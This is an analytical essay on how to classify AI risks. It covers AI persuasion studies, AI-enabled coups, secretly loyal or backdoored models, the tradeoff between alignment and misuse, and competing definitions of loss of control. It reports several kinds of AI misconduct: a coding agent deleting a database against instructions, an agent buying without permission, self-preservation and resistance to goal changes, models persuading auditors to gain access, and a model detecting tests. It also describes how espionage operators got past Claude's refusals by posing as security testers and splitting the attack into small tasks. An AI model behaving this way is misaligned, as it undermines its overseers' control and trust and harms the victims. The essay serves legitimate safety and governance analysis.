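AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while elite debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants mostly could not tell which persuaders had made things up.

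On OpenAI's 2023 scale, these models clearly exceed the description of medium, since they are much more persuasive than a conversation with a randomly chosen person. Whether they rate high depends on what counts as a "country-wide change agent." If they do rate high, the 2023 rules would have barred their release unless safeguards lowered the rating.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, however, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also found no detectable effect on a new decision about donating, about four and a half months after the fourth experiment.

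The experiments pose a problem for frameworks that single out manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to persuade people by giving them information, which most people would not call manipulation, and it still beat every group of human persuaders. The more serious danger may be a chatbot that argues at length and makes many claims that nobody checks.

As a rough illustration, suppose a party's chatbot holds such a conversation with one in ten voters the day before an election, with the same effect as in the experiments. Average support for its position across the electorate would rise by about 1.3 points out of 100, and about 0.2 points would remain ten months later. A change in opinion doesn't always change a vote, and few people would spend 14 minutes (the median in the first experiment) debating policy with a party's chatbot. Still, a shift of this size could decide a close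 election, and the winner would stay in office after the effect had faded.

None of this would directly cause anything close to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If those are the right units for measuring harm, OpenAI was justified in leaving mass persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework. But choosing those units settles most of the question in advance, because the threshold then leaves out serious harms such as a country's elections no longer being fair.

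The experiments may matter more for loss of control. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that misaligned systems could use persuasion on the people who audit them. They also note that AI was most persuasive in long text conversations, which are hard to reproduce outside a paid study. That is reassuring for the general public, but engineers at an AI company may exchange messages with a model for hours every day, and a misaligned model trying to gain more access would have to convince only a few of them. It would not matter much if they changed their minds ten months later. However, an engineer who knows that a model may be misaligned has much better reasons to be suspicious than a volunteer in an online survey, and nobody in these experiments had to decide whether to trust the system they were talking to.

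Of the routes to severe harm, the frameworks cover loss of control through persuasion least. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control describe models that deceive people and evade monitoring, but not models that persuade people by argument. Google tests for manipulation as a form of misuse.

Persuasive models could also give power to the companies that make them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer could give one side of a political contest an advantage by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if both sides had equal access to the models. OpenAI's safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models would not obviously prevent this, since the model would be doing what its developer wanted.

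## People who seize power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to take power without winning an election. By contrast, a company that biases its chatbot towards one candidate still needs that candidate to win.

A coup normally needs soldiers to follow the plotters' orders and officials to keep the ministries running, so it can fail if too many of them refuse. If AI systems did that work, the plotters would no longer need their agreement. Davidson and colleagues worry about three developments that would make a coup easier: AI systems loyal to a leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to advanced capabilities.

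### Three ways to take over a government

A president who has lost an election might order the army's drones to surround parliament. Soldiers might refuse, but drones designed to obey the head of state would not. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, calls this a flawed command structure, because the system is loyal to an official instead of to the rule of law. The loyalty is not secret, and it need not come from bad intent. The generals may have wanted a short chain of command in wartime, and the president may have thought of a coup only years later. A test before delivery would have shown that the system met its specification.

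A system with a hidden loyalty secretly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) calls that person or organisation the system's principal. A defence ministry might believe that it controls its drones when they really act for a foreign state, or for the chief executive of the company that built them. The drones would then be misaligned from the ministry's point of view and also a working tool for whoever planted the loyalty.

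*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises the same research, distinguishes hidden loyalties by what activates them and by how much freedom the model has to choose its actions. A model with the narrowest kind does one particular thing when it encounters a password. A model with the broadest kind looks for opportunities in every conversation and uses its own judgement about what would help its principal, who may never send it an order. Such a model would behave much like one pursuing its own aims, except that somebody else would benefit.

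A few executives or officials with exclusive access to the most capable models could seize power even if no AI system were flawed. They could use the models to plan a coup, persuade others to give up power, or break into the government's computers. Hadshar describes a group that hacks many military AI systems at once, then disables them or uses them in the coup. The group's own model follows its instructions perfectly, but the general in command can no longer control the military's systems. An investigator who examined only those systems would classify the incident as loss of control rather than misuse.

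| Route | Who intends the harm | Whether the system obeys | Who has lost control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open loyalty to a leader | The leader, perhaps long after the system entered service | Yes | Parliament, courts and citizens |
| Hidden loyalty | Whoever planted it | It serves its principal and deceives its official operators | The operators, and citizens if the coup succeeds |
| Exclusive access | The group with access | Yes, though any systems the group hacks no longer obey their owners | Everyone outside the group |

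Most experimental evidence for hidden loyalties concerns the narrow kind. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Lamerton and Roger trained open-weight models in 2026 to favour a principal under specific conditions. Auditors without access to the models' internals could not tell them from ordinary models under realistic conditions, and asking the models directly never exposed the loyalty. It is unclear whether current methods can produce the broad kind, which the LessWrong post *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* treats as more worrying.

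Whether a model's behavior counts as a hidden loyalty depends on intent. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said that this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, users received the same answers they would have received had it been deliberate, but it was not a hidden loyalty, because the research agenda's definition requires that somebody caused the loyalty on purpose.

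### How likely such a coup is

Hadshar acknowledges that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and lists several reasons why power might stay distributed. AI might never become capable enough, or competitors might keep pace with the leading developer. Voters, courts, the media and most of today's powerful people would have a lot to lose, and would resist if they could tell what was happening. People trying to seize power might also hesitate to rely on AI that could turn on them.

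Hadshar replies that rivalry between states could rush armies into using AI before they have tested it properly, and that a coup may not need much force. A few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. She considers the probability of extreme power concentration high enough to be very concerning, but gives no number, and calls the economic routes to it "quite speculative". This seems fair, because the mechanisms are plausible but there is hardly any direct evidence that they would work against a functioning state. Hadshar is arguing for more work on the problem, so a committed sceptic would probably put the objections more strongly.

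### Why lists have trouble with a coup

The president's coup is misuse, because the president intends it and uses AI to carry it out. It is also an attack on political security, because it ends the country's ability to make policy by legitimate means. In a powerful country, it would probably be catastrophic under Chin's definition. However, a bloodless coup might fall below the casualty and damage thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and California's SB 53.

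Whether the coup is also a loss of control depends on whose control matters. Five people in the palace can still direct the drones, correct them and switch them off, and nobody else in the country can. The usual definitions of loss of control exclude this case because somebody is still in charge of the system. Citizens might reasonably find no comfort in that, but if their loss counted, an ordinary coup carried out with tanks would also count as a loss of control over the tanks. The citizens have lost control of their government, which they used to exercise through elections and courts.

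Surveillance and persuasion are also more dangerous in the hands of a group trying to seize power than they look on their own. Persuasion that wears off within months could be enough for a group that needs to shift opinion only until it controls the army and the courts. Hadshar imagines personalised campaigns to win over each member of Congress, and AI advisers subtly biased towards the companies that built them. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes advanced surveillance as a way a small group could subjugate everyone else for a long time.

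Citizens would also have fewer ways to resist. Strikes hurt a government that needs workers, and uprisings can succeed when soldiers change sides. Hadshar argues that neither would have much effect if AI did the work and the fighting. Hadshar also argues that AI systems could preserve a dictator's values after the dictator's death.

A list that puts surveillance and persuasion in a milder class of political harms therefore misplaces their most dangerous use. Putting every camera and campaign advertisement in the top class would be just as wrong. Because the same camera can be used in a car park or by a dictatorship, severity has to be judged scenario by scenario.

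### The tradeoff between misalignment and misuse

Many safety researchers hope that alignment will prevent a takeover by AI. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that alignment could make a takeover by people easier. Their argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than people.

Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a misaligned AGI would have a reason to take them from humanity. An aligned AGI would pursue the goals of the people who control it, and those people might want to dominate everyone else. To carry out a long plan, they would need an AGI that reliably does what they want, which a misaligned one would not. Aligning AGI would therefore reduce the danger that it takes power for itself, but would also give people who want to seize power a system they need.

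The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that this tradeoff follows from the definition of alignment, because a completely aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree, because a system could be aligned with more than its operators. If it were aligned with every being that has moral claims, nobody would be left outside the group to become a victim. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to take over but not enough for its operators to use it in a coup. They conclude that the tradeoff probably exists in practice but isn't logically necessary.

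They also distinguish two forms of alignment. A system with *static* alignment shares a group's present goals and may keep them after the group's goals change. A system with *dynamic* alignment changes its goals along with the group's. If a president who respected the constitution later stopped respecting it, dynamically aligned drones would adopt the new goals, while drones statically aligned to the president's earlier goals would be of little use to the president. But the statically aligned drones might also keep their old goals when the president had a good reason to change them.

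Several common safety techniques could also help someone seize power with AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Constitutional AI uses feedback from a language model instead. Representation engineering alters a model's internal activity directly, for instance to make it more honest. A designer could use any of these to make a model dishonest or willing to help with a coup. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced the second technique, acknowledges that its methods make it "easier to train pernicious systems". *Corrigibility*, a common aim of safety research, means that people can correct a system from outside. This helps if the system has bad goals, but it also lets whoever is in charge replace good goals with bad ones.

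### Whether the argument works

The argument is more convincing for coups than for misuse in general. A terrorist may need only one dangerous answer from an unreliable model, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that partial alignment might be enough for a single catastrophic act. But a coup takes many steps, and drones that ignored one order in ten would put it at serious risk.

The argument also depends on what an aligned model is compared with. A model that nobody can steer is nearly useless to everyone, including plotters, so by that comparison almost anything that makes AI useful adds to the risk of misuse. But developers now start from models that already follow instructions fairly well, and some further alignment work, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, is meant to make misuse harder. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that users often get round these refusals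 and that a little extra training can remove them. This shows that the protection is weak but, as they acknowledge, not that the techniques add to the danger. They do not measure how much danger alignment adds, and they call the question "necessarily speculative".

Refusals would offer even less protection against the people who design the model. If a company trained its model to refuse any part in a coup, executives who controlled the training could train the refusal away. The company could try to prevent this by building a model that resists changes to its goals, but then nobody could correct the model if those goals turned out to be wrong. Safety researchers usually count a model's tendency to preserve its own goals as a step towards takeover by AI, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that it might make some forms of misuse harder.

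The tradeoff between preventing loss of control and preventing misuse seems hard to avoid here. An AI system that accepts correction has to accept it from someone, so unless laws or institutions limit who can correct it, making it easier to correct also helps people plotting to seize power. If some people would hesitate to stage a coup with AI they did not trust, better alignment would also remove that deterrent.

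Other measures reduce both risks. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that anyone who attempted such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to keep it in check. If so, preventing coups also helps prevent AI takeovers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect outside risk assessments, clearer liability and less racing between developers to reduce both risks. Hadshar says the same of alignment audits, which make it harder for people or AI systems to tamper with a model's objectives.

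A good reason to list takeover by AI and takeover by people separately is that a remedy can lower one risk while raising the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that making a model more obedient lowers the chance of a takeover by AI from 4% to 2% and raises the chance of a takeover by people from 1% to 3%. A single entry called "takeover" would show 5% both before and after, so it would give the developer no reason to ask who can give the model orders, even though takeover by people would now be the larger risk.

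A measure against one kind of misuse can also make another kind easier. If a developer lets only a few vetted customers use its best model, terrorists will find it harder to get help from it, but the developer and those customers gain the exclusive access that makes a coup easier. Hadshar notes that more government oversight of AI companies could likewise make a coup by executives harder but a coup by officials easier.

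### Where the case belongs

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, classifies the seizure of power as misuse. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* lists five dangers: autonomy risks, misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, economic disruption and indirect effects. The best argument for calling a coup misuse is that people decide to stage it, so the remedy has to include restraints on people.

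Amodei associates misuse for destruction with rogue actors such as terrorists, and misuse for seizing power with actors who are already powerful, such as a dictator or a rogue company. The distinction matters because banning suspicious accounts would not stop an AI company's chief executive from using its models to seize power.

"Misuse" can become too broad, however. A commenter on *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* proposed renaming its "AI-enabled dystopia" branch "long-term AI misuse". That branch includes lasting rule by a small group, but it also includes a future in which competition leaves humanity powerless, which could happen without anyone intending it.

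80,000 Hours lists extreme power concentration separately from power-seeking AI, catastrophic misuse and gradual disempowerment. The best argument for this is that most people could lose their say in important decisions without a coup. In one of Hadshar's fictional scenarios, a company called Apex AI gets three of the nine seats on a council overseeing American AI development, and supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2035, executives at Apex and another company could seize control of the council but do not need to, because their systems draft most of its proposals and filter the information that reaches other members. Hadshar also suggests that governments would have less reason to serve voters if most tax revenue came from AI companies. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she described elections that continue as usual while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment.

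Some concentration of power is deliberate, and some follows from economic pressures that nobody designed. A taxonomy entry defined by outcome can include both, but it will overlap with entries defined by cause. Hadshar reserves the term for a world in which a handful of people make all the important decisions, so a coup against a single government may not qualify. Amodei's list splits the subject differently, placing extreme concentration of wealth under economic disruption.

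A taxonomy could also group coups with AI takeover, as two kinds of takeover. The best argument for this is that the routes to power and many of the defences are the same. *AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with hidden loyalties and other tampering, lists misaligned AI as a possible attacker alongside nation states, insiders and terrorists. It gives the AI the same means of access as a human insider, through training infrastructure and data. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) adds that these attackers might work together. The same safeguards on training data can often protect against all of them.

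Kwon and colleagues argue that a hidden loyalty, unlike misalignment that emerges by accident, has a specific principal, which gives defenders something to look for. Auditors can check whether a model treats one country's interests differently from those of comparable countries. This test could easily miss a model with strange aims of its own, because no country or company would benefit from them.

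It seems best to list the two kinds of takeover side by side, with a separate entry for each. Developers could then see where one defence covers both and where a remedy for one makes the other worse. This arrangement works less well for Apex AI, whose executives gain power so gradually that nobody could say when they took over.

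## How much "loss of control" covers

In the Apex AI story, every AI system does what its owner wants, so by the usual definitions nobody has lost control, though the other council members might say they have. Researchers have proposed narrower and wider meanings of "loss of control", and the choice between them affects how much the term overlaps with misuse.

### A scale of severity

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, looked for a definition of loss of control that governments could act on, but did not find one. The Gladstone Action Plan, which they reviewed, uses the term only for a system so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, that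 includes a chatbot that ignores a request for British spelling. Other sources differ on whether the system must be more intelligent than people, and whether people can ever regain control.

Older industries' uses of "loss of control" are little help in defining it for AI, because none involves a machine that might act on plans of its own. In aviation, the term can mean that an aircraft leaves its flight path. For car regulators it can mean a skid, and in the nuclear industry a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source.

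Stix and colleagues therefore studied scenarios instead of definitions. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and kept the passages that explained in detail how an outcome came about. Of these scenarios, 40 fitted at least one of four definitions, including the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's and the EU code's. They then dropped every scenario whose outcome they could not price in dollars, which left 12.

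They wanted to place the 12 scenarios on a graph with two axes. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes halfway, without having to stand the fallen ones up again. Because the scenarios said little about persistence, Stix and colleagues used one estimate of economic cost for both axes and converted it to a score:

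score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

An event that costs $1 scores 0, and one that costs $550 trillion scores 100. Applied to half of the scenarios, the formula gives these results:

| Scenario | Basis of the estimate | Cost | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An AI system hacks into banks and uses the money to bribe its overseers | The scenario mentions "billions of dollars" | $3 billion | 64 |
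| An email assistant slowly makes people anxious and distrustful | One more American adult in a hundred has an anxiety disorder | $6.3 billion a year | 66 |
| An AI system misreads Chinese manoeuvres and starts a regional conflict | Two estimates for a conflict over Taiwan | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| An AI system helps terrorist groups make and release biological weapons | The cost of COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
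| An AI system releases a lethal virus | 25% to 35% of humanity dies, at $50,000 per life | $120 trillion | 96 |
| AI systems kill everyone | An average of the world's total wealth and an older estimate for extinction | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

Two thresholds divide the graph into three degrees. *Deviation* falls below the lower threshold, a score of 62. It causes some harm but is easy to contain, and Stix and colleagues do not count it as loss of control. Their examples are a coding agent that deleted a company's database after being told to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, with extinction as the main example. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded and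 four are strict.

The lower threshold comes from a 2011 assessment of national dangers led by the US Department of Homeland Security. The assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of at least $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. For floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, it used $100 million. Stix and colleagues chose the highest figure. This choice made no difference to their 12 scenarios, which all cost more than either figure, but it would matter to an agency sorting real incidents. The upper threshold is only illustrative, because Stix and colleagues found no numerical definition of an existential catastrophe. Apollo Research's summary, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), describes the taxonomy as approximate but still recommends that laws distinguish the three degrees.

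### What the price leaves out

Using one cost for both axes puts every scenario on the diagonal, so the graph has only one dimension. Suppose an agent copies itself to servers in 40 countries and then does nothing. It has cost almost nothing so far, but removing it would be extremely hard. It should score low on severity and high on persistence, but the method would score it low on both and put it beside the deleted database. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the two quantities can differ, though they think the difference is small for their 12 scenarios.

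They also infer from the graph that "loss of control" does not refer to small events, since no scenario fell below the lower threshold. This is weak evidence, because people write scenarios to warn about disasters, and hardly anyone would write a detailed one about a minor incident. The 12 scenarios are useful evidence of what worries researchers, but not of where a legal definition should stop.

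Political harm is particularly hard to value in money. In the earlier example of the election official, an agent caused the wrong candidate to win, and repeating the vote cost $3 million. That gives a score of 44, well within the range for deviation. If nobody discovered the deception, there would be no repeat vote and the score would be even lower.

Stix and colleagues also excluded human disempowerment, in which people are alive but powerless, because it is so uncertain. Two of their sources, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Joe Carlsmith, are about AI permanently disempowering humanity. Both treat extinction as one way this could happen, and Stix and colleagues counted both as extinction scenarios.

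Finally, they consider only malfunctions, including misalignment, as possible triggers. They do not include a person ordering a system to escape human control, although in one scenario the AI manipulates terrorists.

The degrees are still useful for emergency planning, because a government needs different plans for a deleted database and a continent-wide blackout. They are less useful for deciding what belongs in the category, as the email assistant shows. Its makers could have switched it off at any time, but people took years to notice the pattern. The case resembles the one in the election story where a firm trains a system to win attention, and it counts as bounded loss of control mainly because treating the anxiety costs a lot of money.

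### Losing control without a villain or a rebellion

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) is about the kind of outcome that Stix and colleagues excluded. In Chin and colleagues' summary of the argument, incentives could lead the economy, culture and the state each to stop following human preferences, until people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system deceiving its overseers.

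The argument is that institutions serve people now partly because of laws and elections, and partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can replace people in most of these roles, institutions have less reason to do what people want.

Suppose a haulage firm replaces its drivers with AI, then its dispatchers, then most of its managers. Each step saves money, and a rival that refuses to follow loses contracts. If this happens across the economy, wages become a smaller share of income and companies sell more of their output to other automated companies. Production then depends less on what households want.

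Culture could change in a similar way if AI systems write much of what people read and choose which ideas reach them. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 field experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on the algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, and the change remained after they went back to a chronological feed. The experiment is decent evidence that a feed can have a lasting effect on opinion, but it falls far short of showing that people have lost their influence over culture.

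As Hadshar described, a government that gets its taxes from AI companies has less reason to serve voters. Voters who wanted to slow the process would also be learning about it from AI-filtered news.

This is a serious problem for any list that has only misuse and loss of control. The haulage firm isn't misusing AI, because it intends no harm. It also hasn't lost control of its systems in the usual sense, because it could switch them off this afternoon, although it would then go bankrupt. People as a whole cannot change the overall direction, even though every owner can control their own system. The International AI Safety Report calls handing over decisions in this way passive loss of control and covers it mostly under systemic risks. The two-part lists of xAI and NAVER have no category for systemic risks.

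### Could people simply stop?

A sceptic could reply that people would still own the companies and have the vote, so they could reverse the process whenever they disliked it. Some companies have already reversed it. Chin and colleagues describe how the payments company Klarna let an AI assistant do the work of 700 customer service agents, found that service got worse, and started hiring people again.

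Klarna reversed course because its AI assistant was worse than its staff at difficult cases. If the assistant had been better, Klarna would have had no commercial reason to rehire anyone. The case is reassuring about AI that does a job badly, but gradual disempowerment is a worry about AI that outperforms people. Ownership is a stronger safeguard for people who own a lot than for those who live on wages.

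Even if well-aligned AI systems warned their owners, the warnings wouldn't remove the competitive pressure to automate. An honest adviser might correctly tell the haulage firm that automation is bad for society and that the firm would be ruined if it alone refused to automate. The firm needs a rule that also binds its competitors. Governments have made such rules before, for example on child labour and pollution, although a country might hesitate if its rivals didn't adopt them too.

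History also partly supports the sceptic. Chin and colleagues observe that few people can now light a fire by rubbing sticks together, and that this leaves nobody worse off, because matches are easy to buy. Past automation generally left people able to do more, but there was still plenty of work that only people could do. The comparison fails if AI eventually does nearly all of that work.

The complaint that the theory of gradual disempowerment is vague is harder to answer. There may be no single day on which humanity becomes disempowered, and a decline in wages could have many causes. Kulveit and colleagues' proposal to estimate how disempowered people are would help. They also distinguish absolute disempowerment from relative disempowerment, in which people might become richer while their share of influence shrank, and many might not object. For now the mechanisms are plausible, but the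 evidence is mostly about their individual parts, and nobody knows whether those parts would combine to disempower humanity.

### Control as getting what you set out to get

Chin and colleagues start from the person who loses control rather than the machine. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that require some action, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, or a fair lottery, because winning it is luck.

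They call whoever sets the goal an *entity*, which may be a person, a company or a country, and whatever the entity uses to achieve it a *system*. An entity must meet four requirements to be in control:

- It can set goals and change them when circumstances change.
- Its system has a working *control loop*, which senses what is happening, decides what to do and acts.
- Its system has *requisite variety*, a term from cybernetics for enough capacity to deal with whatever the environment does. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks it.
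- The goals of the system's parts are sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole. A delivery company loses control of its parcels if a driver steals them, although the driver is in perfect control of the truck.

Control is relative to a goal. Chin and colleagues write it as a function *f*(*g*, *s*), which returns "yes" if the entity can reliably achieve goal *g* with system *s*. An entity controls a goal if *f* returns "yes" for at least one system available to it, and it may control some goals but not others.

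Whether control has been lost also depends on the level being considered. If one truck skids off the road, its driver has lost control of it, but the delivery company can send another and still deliver on time. Some passengers on the Titanic lost control of when and how they reached New York but kept control of the more important goal of staying alive.

People can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, a document takes much less work to forge with AI than to check, so courts that have to deal with AI-generated fake evidence could become unable to reach reliable verdicts, even if every AI system involved did exactly what its user asked.

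### A voter and a campaign's chatbot

Suppose a voter wants her local hospital to stay open. She asks a campaign's chatbot about it, and the chatbot, following its instructions, falsely tells her that its candidate will protect the hospital. She votes for him, he wins, and he closes it.

In Chin and colleagues' terms, her control loop failed at sensing. She made a sensible decision and acted on it, but she based it on false information. She may also have lacked requisite variety, if the chatbot made 30 claims in an evening and she had time to check two. If she relied on the chatbot as an adviser, part of her system served the campaign's goal instead of her own.

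The chatbot could also have persuaded her to stop caring about the hospital and vote for a tax cut. This case is harder to judge, because people often change their goals for good reasons. Chin and colleagues would count it as a loss of control if the new goal did not serve her higher goals, such as having her elderly mother treated near home.

One vote almost never decides an election, so the voter never had reliable control over who won. Her goal has to be more modest, and Chin and colleagues describe it as casting the vote that best suits her interests. The electorate as a whole controls the result. It may keep that control if the chatbot misleads a few hundred people, but if the chatbot misleads enough voters, they lose their main means of keeping the government's goals in line with their own.

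The campaign, meanwhile, kept control of its chatbot. It set a goal, the chatbot worked as intended, and the campaign could have switched it off at any time. Under the EU code's definition, this is misuse without loss of control. Under the definition Chin and colleagues use, the campaign's misuse caused the voter's loss of control. Since one term describes the cause and the other the effect, it makes little sense to ask which of them the case belongs to.

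This fits the voter and the citizens in the coup scenarios well, but it makes the category very broad. Almost any successful crime, with or without AI, stops a victim from achieving some goal. Chin and colleagues accept this breadth. They write that loss of control happens "all the time", and their examples include missed trains and governments that lose elections. In the election example, the government loses control of its goal of staying in office while the electorate exercises its own control.

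Loss of control in this sense need not be bad, because the definition does not depend on whether the goal is good. If the police freeze a gang's bank accounts, the gang loses control of its plans. Chin and colleagues therefore recommend asking who lost control, of what, and whether they can recover. Those are good questions to ask about an incident, but they do not determine which incidents a regulator should count as loss of control.

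### Intentional loss of control

The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) takes a position between these extremes. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, including staff of AI companies and government institutes. Like the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, it counts only cases where AI systems operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. But it accepts a wide range of causes, from accidental to intentional. The loss may involve one system or many, people may give up control passively, and AI systems may gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence, as Kulveit and colleagues describe.

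One intentional route to loss of control is releasing a highly autonomous agent. The Singapore Consensus cites two existing projects, Conway and Moltbook, as evidence that agents can already act with a high degree of independence, even earning cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. It reports fears that such systems could become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace", though its contributors judged in July 2026 that capabilities were not yet sufficient for a loss of control.

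"Intentional" can mean that someone intended the loss of control or that they intended harm. Suppose a hobbyist gives an agent some money, tells it to stay alive, and deliberately throws away the password that would let him stop it. He intends the loss of control but no harm, so this isn't misuse as this report defines it. A terrorist who does the same with an agent that attacks hospitals intends both. A fraudster whose agent starts copying itself without being told to intends harm but not the loss of control. A list that records only whether an event was "intentional" would group the hobbyist with the terrorist and have no clear place for the fraudster.

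### What a behavioural score can measure

Chin and colleagues report that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues (2026) proposed seven indicators for assessing loss of control from a model's behaviour: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, and behavioural drift.

A score built from such indicators could show whether one model behaves worse than another on the same tests, or whether new versions are getting worse. It would not give the probability that people will lose control, because it mainly measures propensity, only one of the International AI Safety Report's three conditions. A model that often resists shutdown in a sealed test environment may be less dangerous than one that rarely resists but runs a power grid.

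A low behavioural score may also be misleading. The Singapore Consensus describes a test of a Claude model in which Apollo Research found so many remarks about being tested that it could not treat the results as reliable evidence of alignment. A behavioural score would also not detect gradual disempowerment, because a haulage firm's dispatch system could contribute to it while being honest, obedient and easy to switch off.

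Manipulation and deception raise the opposite problem. The campaign's chatbot would do badly on tests for both if it were given the campaign's instructions, even though the campaign controls it completely. A tester would have to record who asked for the deception before counting it as a sign of loss of control.

### Too narrow or too wide

The definitions disagree most about cases at the edges:

| Case | Stix and colleagues | Singapore Consensus | Chin and colleagues |
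| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A coding agent deletes a database | Deviation, so no | No | Yes, for the database's owner |
| An agent copies itself to 40 countries and does nothing | Deviation, if priced by its cost so far | Yes, if nobody has a clear way to remove it | Yes, for anyone who wants it off their servers |
| A campaign's chatbot deceives voters on instruction | No, since nothing malfunctioned | No | Yes, for the voters |
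| Institutions gradually stop responding to people | Out of scope | Yes | Yes, for humanity |

A narrow definition would delay reporting. If an agency accepted reports only of events that caused more than $1.4 billion in damage, it would not hear about the self-copying agent until the agent had done that much. Stix and colleagues themselves warn that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine". An agency that used the widest definition could receive a report from every victim of a convincing phishing email, and it would duplicate the work of the police, who treat these cases as fraud.

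A definition close to the Singapore Consensus's seems best for the core of the category. It should cover AI systems that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down, regardless of who caused this or how much damage has followed. The size of the harm and the difficulty of reversing it then need separate estimates in each case. It is also worth recording whose goals failed, because the deceived voter would appear nowhere else in the record.

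Gradual disempowerment fits less well under "loss of control", even though the Singapore Consensus includes it. An off switch is the obvious remedy for the self-copying agent, but it wouldn't help with the haulage firm, which already has one. Tax policy, competition law and stronger democratic institutions might help in the firm's case, though they would do little about the agent. This is a good reason to list gradual disempowerment separately, as a structural risk.

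The email assistant would then count as neither misuse nor loss of control, because its makers meant no harm and could have switched it off. A list with only those two categories would leave it out, and broadening either category to include it would also bring in many cases that have little else in common with it.

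## Incidents that mix human intent with AI conduct

The email assistant is fictional, so its makers' intentions are known. Investigators of a real incident have to find out what people wanted, what they told the AI system to do and what it did unasked. Claude models did most of the work in two well-documented attempted cyberattacks, but people wanted the victims attacked in only one of them.

### An espionage campaign run mostly by a model

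In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed spies using Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to break into the computers of roughly 30 organisations. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

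The operators chose the targets. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. The operators gave approval at a few important points, such as before a break-in and before data left a network.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators got round this by claiming to work for cybersecurity firms testing defences, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate.

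Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work independently, based on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. At the busiest times, thousands of requests came in at several per second, too fast for a person to direct each one. Anthropic's examples fit the estimate. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. The operator's share of the time would be somewhere between 1% and 14%.

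Critics doubted the figure because Anthropic published no internet addresses, malicious files or logs from the campaign. Security firms usually publish such details so that others can check their networks for the same attacker. Anthropic told the authorities and some of the affected organisations what it had found, but outsiders cannot reproduce the estimate.

Anthropic also doesn't say what unit of work it counted, and it can see only what people do with Claude. If the operators spent months building the software that coordinated the attack, that work is probably missing from the total. The figure is decent evidence that the model carried out most of the steps in the sessions Anthropic saw, but much weaker evidence that it did most of the work in the whole campaign.

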